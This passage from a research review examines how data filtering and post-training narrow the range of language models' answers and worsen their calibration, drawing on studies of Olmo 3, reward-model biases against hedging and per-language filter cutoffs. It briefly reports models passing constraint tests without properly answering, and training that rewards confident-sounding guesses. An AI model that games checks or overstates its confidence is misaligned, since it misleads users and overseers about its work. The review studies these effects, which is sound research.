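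Models guided by such checks have found answers they could not have copied. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that He and colleagues give as an example, trained on millions of mathematical problems translated automatically into formal language. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, had a language model write many programs, scored each one automatically and built on the best. In 2023 it found a larger cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. This result shows that a model can produce an answer absent from its training data, but it is not evidence about training with verifiable rewards, because FunSearch did not retrain its language model.

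A proof checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Other checks can be incomplete too. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, models passed constraint tests without answering properly.

The model must also produce the right answer before a check can reward it. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.1%, a batch of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including it. So how typical an answer is still affects whether the model tries it, even when it doesn't affect the reward.

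### A capped bonus for improbable answers

Developers can counter this by rewarding a model for trying unusual solutions. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, which stands for curiosity-driven exploration, do the reverse of the likelihood bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried. Their bonus *B* is the negative of the answer's average log-likelihood per token, so it is larger for less predictable text. They add it to the correctness reward *r* with a cap:

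$$\tilde r = r+\omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets its cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with α = ω = 1 and κ = 3, the bonus is at most one third.

| Answer | Average log-likelihood | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and unusual | −1.0 | 1.33 |
| Correct and familiar | −0.1 | 1.10 |
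| Wrong and unusual | −1.0 | −0.67 |
| Wrong and familiar | −0.1 | −0.90 |

With these settings, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The reward is highest for unusual correct answers and lowest for familiar wrong ones, so the bonus also discourages confident mistakes.

Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with and without the bonus. The bonus raised average accuracy on four tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME 2024, it raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%. When they kept the bonus at full strength throughout training, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without it. The best schedule kept the bonus high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

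These gains are modest and come from one model in one subject. They suggest that unusual reasoning is worth exploring when a reliable check can reject the failures. Without such a check, the same bonus would also reward unusual reasoning that is wrong.

### The surprisingly popular rule

For some questions, only a minority of people know the right answer, and nobody can check it automatically. In 2017, the economist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find it. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Their method picks the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most.

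Suppose 50% of people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, 30% correctly say Canberra and 20% say Melbourne. Those who know it is Canberra also know that many people will say Sydney. Few of the others expect anyone to say Canberra.

| Answer | Actual share | Sydney voters' prediction | Canberra voters' prediction | Melbourne voters' prediction | Average prediction | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
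| Sydney | 50% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 65.5% | −15.5 |
| Canberra | 30% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 14.5% | +15.5 |
| Melbourne | 20% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 20% | 0 |

Under this rule, Canberra wins even though it gets fewer votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) notes that the rule has found the correct answer in many experiments where the majority was wrong. The paper adapts the rule to groups of language models by estimating, from one model's answer, how likely another model is to give each answer.

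The rule can also select a false belief. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and expect 20% of the public to share it, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is 6.5%, which is below the actual 10%, so the rule selects the theory as true. It fails in this way when a group is larger than outsiders realise. The rule depends on predictions that reflect what people know about the question, as with those who know both the capital and the common mistake.

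Applying it to repeated answers from a single model is harder to justify. The answers all come from the same training, so there is no informed minority with separate knowledge.

### Where a check is available

Answers can be checked automatically in mathematics with formal proofs, programming with good tests, and many puzzles. Developers have little reason to reward agreement or familiarity there, unless checking is too expensive. Training can then make a correct answer common even if it was rare at first.

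Many questions in science, medicine, law and history have known answers, but no program can judge free-form responses to them. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) handles such questions by having the model reason and then measuring how probable the known answer becomes. If one line of reasoning raises that probability to 40% and another only to 5%, the first gets a reward 2.1 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 40/5. The method compares only responses to the same question, so it doesn't penalise a right answer for being improbable to begin with.

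This kind of reward raised average accuracy on four general-knowledge tests from 31.2% to 36.4%, compared with 34.6% for a simple right-or-wrong reward. The full method, which also gives more credit to the most useful parts of the reasoning, reached 37.0%. These methods depend on the reference answers being right. If a developer collects those answers from the web, training can reward a widespread error.

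No program or reference answer can check a new claim about the world. An experiment may settle one years later, but until then a developer has only the opinions of experts, ordinary raters or language models. Quality classifiers can't judge such claims, since the one Gururangan and colleagues tested did not separate reliable news from unreliable news. Expert agreement is useful evidence when the experts have examined a claim independently, but much weaker when they learned the same thing from the same sources. When a claim is disputed, a developer can still check whether a model reports the evidence accurately, and reward that rather than agreement with the majority.

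## What post-training did to the range of answers in Olmo 3

An assistant that gives nearly the same answer every time could have lost its range at any stage of post-training. Typicality bias among raters and preference collapse both act through preference training, so they can't directly explain a loss that happens earlier. Olmo 3's developers released copies of the model from each stage, so researchers can look for the loss stage by stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, writing stories and answering questions on contested topics.

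### Three training lines

One of the 13 copies is the base model. The other 12 come from three lines of training that lead away from it.

Models in the Think line reason at length before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then used preference training, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

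The Instruct model answers directly. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. They then used preference training and reinforcement learning, as before.

The six RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or preference training first. The rewards were for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture of these.

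### How they measured diversity

Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer every prompt 16 times and discarded any written reasoning. They used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average distance between pairs of answers. The distance is near 0 when the answers all have much the same meaning and near 1 when they have little in common. The base model averaged 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11.

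A related measure estimates how many clearly different answers the 16 amount to. By that measure, the base model gave about 3.4 and the final models about 1.8.

Counting distinct phrases would not have shown this narrowing in meaning. In Think's stories, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The base model's average distance rose from 0.32 to 0.37 with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0, so the comparison may slightly understate the loss. They did not repeat this check for the post-trained models.

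### Where the diversity went

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, fine-tuning accounts for the entire net loss of diversity. The Instruct line is harder to interpret because it began from a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. Fine-tuning that model again restored some diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks and reduced the average loss to 38%. Preference training then removed nearly as much diversity as this second round of fine-tuning had restored.

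The Think line's answers were already so alike before preference training that there was little variety left to remove, so the 4% loss doesn't show that preference training is harmless.

RL-Zero stayed diverse largely because it changed little from the base model. A language model judge rated its stories above the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, RL-Zero models got 50 to 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

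Verifiable rewards can also narrow the range of answers. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The model finds the usual solution more often than other solutions, so training rewards the usual one more often.

### Contested topics and common misconceptions

The diversity of Think's answers fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that covers contested topics, and by 79% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives such questions need.

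These large falls are not limited to contested questions. Diversity also fell by 80% on XSum, a test of summarising news articles. The Instruct line lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM despite its wider range of sources. Most of that loss occurred at fine-tuning, although Instruct may have inherited some of it from Think.

Distance in meaning also measures differences of opinion poorly, because arguments for and against a policy can cover the same topics. Karouzos and colleagues therefore added a measure of contradiction. A classifier takes two sentences and estimates whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A score of 0 means the answers imply one another, and a score above 1 means they contradict one another more than they agree.

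On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. A score above 1 means that a model's answers conflicted more than they agreed, so Think's still did slightly, even though their content had converged. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's answers expressed different views or were just inconsistent. The classifier also matches sentences from different answers by position, the first with the first and so on. PRISM answers averaged about 700 words, so many of the paired sentences may have been about different points. Neither measure shows which opinions disappeared.

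Think was less accurate than the base model on TruthfulQA, where converging on the right answers would have been welcome. It answered 8.6% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Taking the most frequent of the 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to models settling on misconceptions.

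This is some of the most direct evidence that post-training can make uncommon correct answers rarer. But every model scored so low that the marking was probably strict, and the base model's more varied answers may have given it more chances to match the answers the marker accepted.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A base model makes many different mistakes, and training that removes them makes its answers more alike without losing anything of value. To separate this quality control from real narrowing, meaning any loss of diversity among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones.

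The table shows two of the tasks. In IFEval, the model must write text that meets constraints a program can check, such as a word limit, and in HumanEval it must write short computer programs.

| Task and answers compared | Base model | Final Instruct model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all answers | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.195 |
| IFEval, correct answers | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| HumanEval, all answers | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.318 |
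| HumanEval, correct answers | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.032 |

For this model, real narrowing accounts for about nine tenths of the fall in answer diversity on IFEval and about one tenth on HumanEval. The paper's overall figures are 83.4% for IFEval and less than 10% for HumanEval.

The HumanEval figure may be too low. A problem counts only if the model solves it at least twice in 16 attempts, which the base model rarely did. The problems it solved that often were probably the easiest, with the fewest sensible ways to write the program. On MBPP, another programming test, Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs directly. The average difference between them fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think, on a scale from 0 to 1.

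PRISM answers can't be split the same way, because contested questions have no agreed correct answers. The AI judge chose Think's answer over the base model's 94% of the time on PRISM, so some of the lost diversity was probably poor text.

### Imitating two teachers

Much of the narrowing in the Think line's range of answers came from imitating two teacher models, before any reward was applied to Olmo's own answers. Bias among the raters behind Olmo's preference data can't explain that part of the narrowing. Rater bias could still have entered indirectly, since the teachers had been through post-training themselves.

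Reasoning before answering could also have narrowed the range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip their reasoning, and report that diversity did not recover. This holds for contested questions, where the final model's diversity score on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. But in their detailed results, diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, while quality dropped sharply.

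The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two lines also differ in their starting points and kinds of examples. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and ten in another.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) offer a different explanation in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*: fine-tuning mostly brings out habits the base model already has. They sampled Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tulu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion, taking 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. In all four models, answers were already very similar after fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. This extends part of the finding by Karouzos and colleagues to larger models and a second model family.

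They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including some metaphors, and asked it for metaphors on five topics. Adding one example that used the model's most common comparison for a topic, such as a river for time, raised that comparison to between 48% and 92% of its answers. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich, or another of the topics to a food, had no such effect.

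Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results support a weaker claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it only five to seven times. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million examples from two teacher models could surely teach new habits too.

In their experiments, base models also converged on certain answers when given suitable prompts. Some of the base model's diversity in the Olmo comparison may therefore come from its failure to respond as an assistant would, so training may have removed fewer good answers than the 62% figure suggests.

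### Fine-tuning on people's answers

If fine-tuning gives a model the same range of answers as its training examples, more varied examples should widen that range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this on four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on answers from people instead of other models.

The researchers measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, two of their answers match 58% of the time. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.41. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

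On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. One model started at 0.99 on a US survey and rose as high as 2.22 before it returned close to 1.

The researchers repeated the test with programs people had written, comparing the programs' structure because exact matches are rare. Before fine-tuning, the four models scored between 0.74 and 1.64, with some below the human level of 1 and some above it. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1.

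A model that reversed the 70 to 30 split would also score 1, so a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model has the right opinions in the right proportions. In the survey results, however, the proportions were also close to the human ones after training. Before training, between 32% and 76% of a model's typical answer distribution would have had to shift to match the human one. Afterwards, it was 6% to 11%.

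This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not have to narrow the range of a model's answers, and it makes the choice of teacher models a more plausible cause of the narrowing in Olmo 3. But the surveys were multiple choice, and the researchers did not follow fine-tuning with preference training, which could narrow the answers again.

### Similar answers from different companies

Developers often train on the output of other companies' models, as Olmo's developers did, and this could make assistants resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers from each model to each request. It reports detailed results for 25 of the models.

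Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with AI-written text as possible causes but tested neither.

The original tests used unrelated answers, which have similarity scores of 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. This makes the similarity look more striking than it is, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original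 tests of answers from the same model, so some of the convergence is real.

The same pattern is visible in the metaphors without a similarity score. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People might well do the same, since the comparison is ancient, but neither study reports human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers for three prompts but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

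In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity of models' answers with that of people's answers. They gave 23 open models 390 requests in 13 languages. About three people had already answered each request. The average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

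The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and a group of people, but Davey and colleagues did not report that check for different models. On these figures, a user who wants a second view would get more variety by asking a different company's model than by asking the same one again, but less than by asking another person.

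## Calibration before and after preference training

When a model gives the same answer every time, a user may assume the answer is right. Whether that is safe depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers also use "calibration" to mean how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches a distribution outside the model, such as the shares of opinion in a population or the frequency of an event.

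A model can be well calibrated without giving answers that match the public's. Suppose it answers 100 questions about popular myths with 95% confidence and gets 95 right. Its confidence is accurate, but if a third of people believe the myths, its answers don't reflect that share.

### How sharpening creates overconfidence

Suppose a base model gives probabilities of 60% and 40% to the two possible answers to each of many questions, and those answers are right at those rates. Preference training might then raise the probabilities to a power γ, as typicality bias among raters would make it do. If γ is 2, they become 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% and 31% after rescaling to add up to 100%. The model has learned nothing new, so its preferred answer is still right 60% of the time, and it is now overconfident by 9 percentage points. With a γ of 5, its confidence would be 88%.

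A developer who looks only at accuracy would see a small improvement, from 52% for an answer drawn at random from the base model (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) to 54% after sharpening. In this example, taking square roots and rescaling reverses the damage by restoring the original 60% and 40%. Real training probably changes the probabilities by different amounts for different questions, so no single correction would undo it completely.

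Pretraining discourages this kind of overconfidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain that a model with the wrong confidence could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, which training should find. In the example, reducing the probability of the model's preferred answer from 69% to 60% lowers the average loss from 0.692 to 0.673 nats. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument. Correcting a model's confidence doesn't necessarily raise its score from a reward model, so training for a higher score can reward overconfidence.

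Pretraining only makes a model match its training text, however, so the model can still be confident in a myth that most pages repeat.

### From GPT-4 to newer open models

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The sharpened model above has an expected calibration error of 9 points.

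OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training raised the model's calibration error from 0.7 to 7.4 points on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base and post-trained versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

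In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer open models. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format that users normally see. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
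|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The error rose for every model, by 15.8 points on average, while accuracy improved by about 5 points. Most of the increase came from post-training itself, and the chat format added 2.7 points. In each family, the error rose less for the larger model. This fits the GPT-4 result, but it doesn't show how the strongest current models behave. Their developers generally don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

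Base models are well calibrated only in the probabilities they assign to answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the models give a percentage confidence for each of the four options, three of which were wrong. Errors ranged from 17 to 52 points for the base models and from 41 to 71 points for the post-trained models in the chat format.

Part of this overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. When the researchers attributed an answer to the user instead of the model, the model's stated confidence in it fell by an average of 18 points. Developers can do the same to get more realistic estimates without retraining.

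### Which stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues tested language models on open-ended questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of models, datasets and answer styles, base models were almost always well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

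Three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were compared to find which training stage worsened calibration. The base version and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version that had also been through preference training. This is the clearest evidence here that preference training worsens calibration, but it comes from a single line of models.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can significantly degrade calibration. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Smoothing, which discourages a model from giving its training answers a probability close to 100%, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

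Calibration can also fail without sharpening. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On school problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the responses was much lower than its accuracy.

### Rewards for confident wording

A model can also express confidence through its choice of words, and reward models respond to this. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an open reward model to score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored an average of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. The replies contained no answers, so correctness can't explain the gaps.

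The preference data behind that reward model showed a weaker version of the pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters dislike doubt but don't particularly like displays of certainty. Part of the dislike may be reasonable, since people often hedge when they don't know the answer, and the comparison did not control for correctness.

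In a quiz game with 25 participants, people relied on answers with plain openings about as often as those with emphatic ones, nearly 90% of the time. When an answer opened with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. An assistant trained to drop its hedges will therefore sound sure of everything, even if its wording is plain.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same bias when confidence was stated as a number. They attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

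They tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A good answer with a reward of 2 gets 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A poor answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

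In all 12 tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a lower calibration error with this second correction than after ordinary preference training. On one set of common-sense questions answered directly, the error fell from 17.3 to 4.6 points, and accuracy was about the same.

However, the same tests are poor evidence that ordinary preference training harms the calibration of stated confidence. Leng and colleagues describe a decline, but the Llama model's calibration error was lower after ordinary training in nine of the 12 tests. This is probably because a model that always claims to be confident becomes better calibrated if it is right more often. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and the error fell from 44 to 26 points.

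Both corrections also rely on the raters or the reward model to identify good answers. If they give a surprising truth a low score, training on the corrected reward lowers the model's confidence in it.

Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including a leader on a current benchmark. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

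Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the models. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each model favoured direct wording on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it did not.

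*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to another incentive for confident guessing. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train for benchmark scores would therefore encourage guessing even if raters had no bias.

### Typicality bias or a dislike of doubt

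Raters might penalise hedges simply because hedged answers are unusual. The high score for plain openings fits this explanation, since Zhou and colleagues found that models rarely used hedges or emphatic phrases unless asked. But the lower reward for hedges than for emphatic phrases does not fit. When asked to express their certainty, base models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, so hedges were apparently more typical.

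Fein and colleagues provide a second reason to treat the biases as separate. Their reward models also scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. The simple correction that worked for hedging did not work well for this bias. This evidence is indirect, because resemblance to one model's style is only loosely related to typicality.

A separate bias against expressed uncertainty therefore better explains the penalty on hedged answers, though a preference for typical text may contribute. None of these studies tested whether the penalty remains after controlling for the log-likelihood of hedged and direct answers. Both biases could lower the score of an unusual truth, because a careful writer is more likely to hedge a claim that contradicts common belief.

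### Calibration and diversity in *Sampling More, Getting Less*

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, call calibration the bottleneck for diversity, but they don't mean confidence calibration. They study 14 models and ask how each divides its probability between valid and invalid continuations of a text. They define two requirements:

- **Order calibration:** every valid next token has at least as high a probability as every invalid one.
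- **Shape calibration:** each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that can follow it.

The second requirement means giving every valid answer the same chance. That is right for a request to name a random US state, but it differs from matching the distribution of views in a population. If people split 70 to 30 between two reasonable opinions, a model with perfect shape calibration would give each opinion half the time.

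To test how well models order unlikely tokens, the researchers forced them to continue a text with tokens from far down their rankings, let them finish, and had another model judge the results. One story began with "In", and the token ranked 507th led to "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which got full marks. The next token in the ranking was in Chinese and led to a poor sentence. Any cutoff by rank must therefore exclude good tokens or admit bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

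Such losses multiply over a text. If each of ten choices preserves 80% of the valid options, 11% of the possible texts remain. When the researchers allowed only valid tokens in the first two steps, a score for variety in meaning rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The scores varied widely, however.

The test with US states separates the shape of a model's probability distribution from its ranking of tokens. The researchers gave a sampling program the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. By keeping that many of the top-ranked tokens and adjusting the temperature, the program got an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to name every state equally often without errors. The model already ranked all the valid options first, but it normally gave a few of them most of the probability. Similarly, GPT-5.5 usually replied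 "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Raising the temperature alone did not solve the problem, because it also made the many invalid tokens more probable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that sampling methods need some signal of validity besides rank. They don't identify which stage of training causes the two failures, so their results don't show that preference training causes them.

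Their test of order also depends on what the judge accepts as valid. The judge was instructed to mark down grammatical errors and non-English text, so it might have counted a good story in AAL as invalid. If it did, a sampling method built on such a judge would increase variety only within standard English.

### Filtering and confidence about rare facts

None of the studies discussed here tested whether filtering pretraining data harms calibration on rare facts or dialects. The multilingual study comes closest, since it includes Yoruba, a language with relatively little text online, but it examined fine-tuning.

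A filter that removes facts would not necessarily make a model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between base models' accuracy and their calibration error when the models answered directly. A model trained on little text about a subject can still be well calibrated if it spreads its probability over several answers.

The danger is greater when a filter changes the balance between competing claims. Suppose 60% of the pages on a question repeat a myth and 40% correct it. If a filter removes half of the corrections and nothing else, 75% of the remaining pages repeat the myth. A base model that matched those pages would give the myth a probability of 75%, although the evidence had not changed.

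The theory gives little reassurance about dialects because it covers only text like the training data. To test the effect of filtering directly, researchers could train two base models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, ask both the same questions in AAL and WME, and compare each model's confidence with its accuracy in each dialect.

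## Curation methods meant to keep rare but legitimate text

Developers can keep more rare text in several ways, such as lowering a filter's cutoff or changing the rewards in post-training. But a method that keeps more text indiscriminately also keeps more noise, so a method's value depends on how well it distinguishes rare but legitimate text from errors.

### A separate cutoff for each group

Suppose a crawl holds 1 million pages in a common variety of a language and 10,000 in a rare one. Quality scores for both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the rare variety's average is one standard deviation lower. The developer keeps the top 10% of the common pages and considers three cutoffs for the rare ones.

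| Cutoff for the rare variety | Rare pages kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the common variety | 113 | 1.1% |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 374 | 3.7% |
| One standard deviation lower | 1,000 | 10% |

The right choice depends on why the scores differ. If they differ only because the classifier scores the rare variety's grammar and spelling lower, the lowest cutoff treats both varieties fairly. If they differ because the rare pages contain more spam and fragments, the lowest cutoff lets in worse text, since the weakest rare page it keeps would only just make the top 39% of the common pages. If each cause accounts for half of the gap, the middle cutoff is right. A developer could find the cause by scoring the same texts in both varieties.

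*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) uses a language detector to begin sorting web text into 1,868 combinations of language and script. Earlier corpora used one confidence cutoff for every language, which can discard legitimate text in languages that the detector easily confuses with a close relative. FineWeb2 instead sets each language's cutoff one standard deviation below its median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For example, a language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a cutoff of 0.85. In tests, models for Arabic and Russian did best with cutoffs above 0.8, while models for Swahili did best at about 0.3.

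The pipeline also adapts simple rules, such as limits on average word length, to each language. Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare ways of doing this. One of the methods they chose sets each language's limit to remove the same fraction of text as the English rule removes from English. They calculated many of the limits from each language's Wikipedia, so encyclopaedic writing still partly defines what counts as normal.

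Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested. This is good evidence for adapting filters to each language, but the tests did not measure bias or diversity, and they compared results by language rather than by dialect.

Separate cutoffs can't supply text that the web lacks. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

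Quality classifiers may also need different cutoffs for different languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on many languages, varied the share of pages it kept, and then trained billion-parameter models on those pages.

| Language | Share of pages kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
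| French | 10% | 40.6% |
| French | 15% | 42.1% |
| Spanish | 10% | 38.6% |
| Spanish | 15% | 39.0% |
| Arabic | 10% | 37.0% |
| Arabic | 20% | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 56% | 37.6% |

The French gain is larger than the 0.8 points by which French results varied when the researchers changed only the random sample used to train the classifier. The Spanish gain is too small to be sure of. The Arabic comparison mixes the effects of filtering and repetition, because the stricter selections were so small that the researchers had to repeat them five or ten times. Still, none of the three languages did best with the strictest filter.

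In another test, a classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text about as well as one trained on French. This suggests developers may be able to rank pages in a small language variety without collecting many good examples of it. However, Turki and colleagues warn that the classifiers may have learned to recognise shared formatting, such as Wikipedia's layout. Such a classifier would still give low scores to legitimate writing in other formats.

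Separate cutoffs are harder to apply to dialects because dialects are difficult to detect. If the existing detector for African American Language (AAL) were used to choose which texts get a lower cutoff, the filter would keep many lists of rappers along with some AAL.

Penedo and colleagues filtered their small-language data to remove pages that were really in a larger, related language. They dropped pages that contained none of the small language's distinctive words, but the word lists were too strict for some languages, including English-based pidgins, so the team kept some pages whose web addresses pointed to the right language. AAL shares even more vocabulary with other varieties of English, so distinctive words alone would miss many AAL pages.

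### Keeping some low-scoring pages at random

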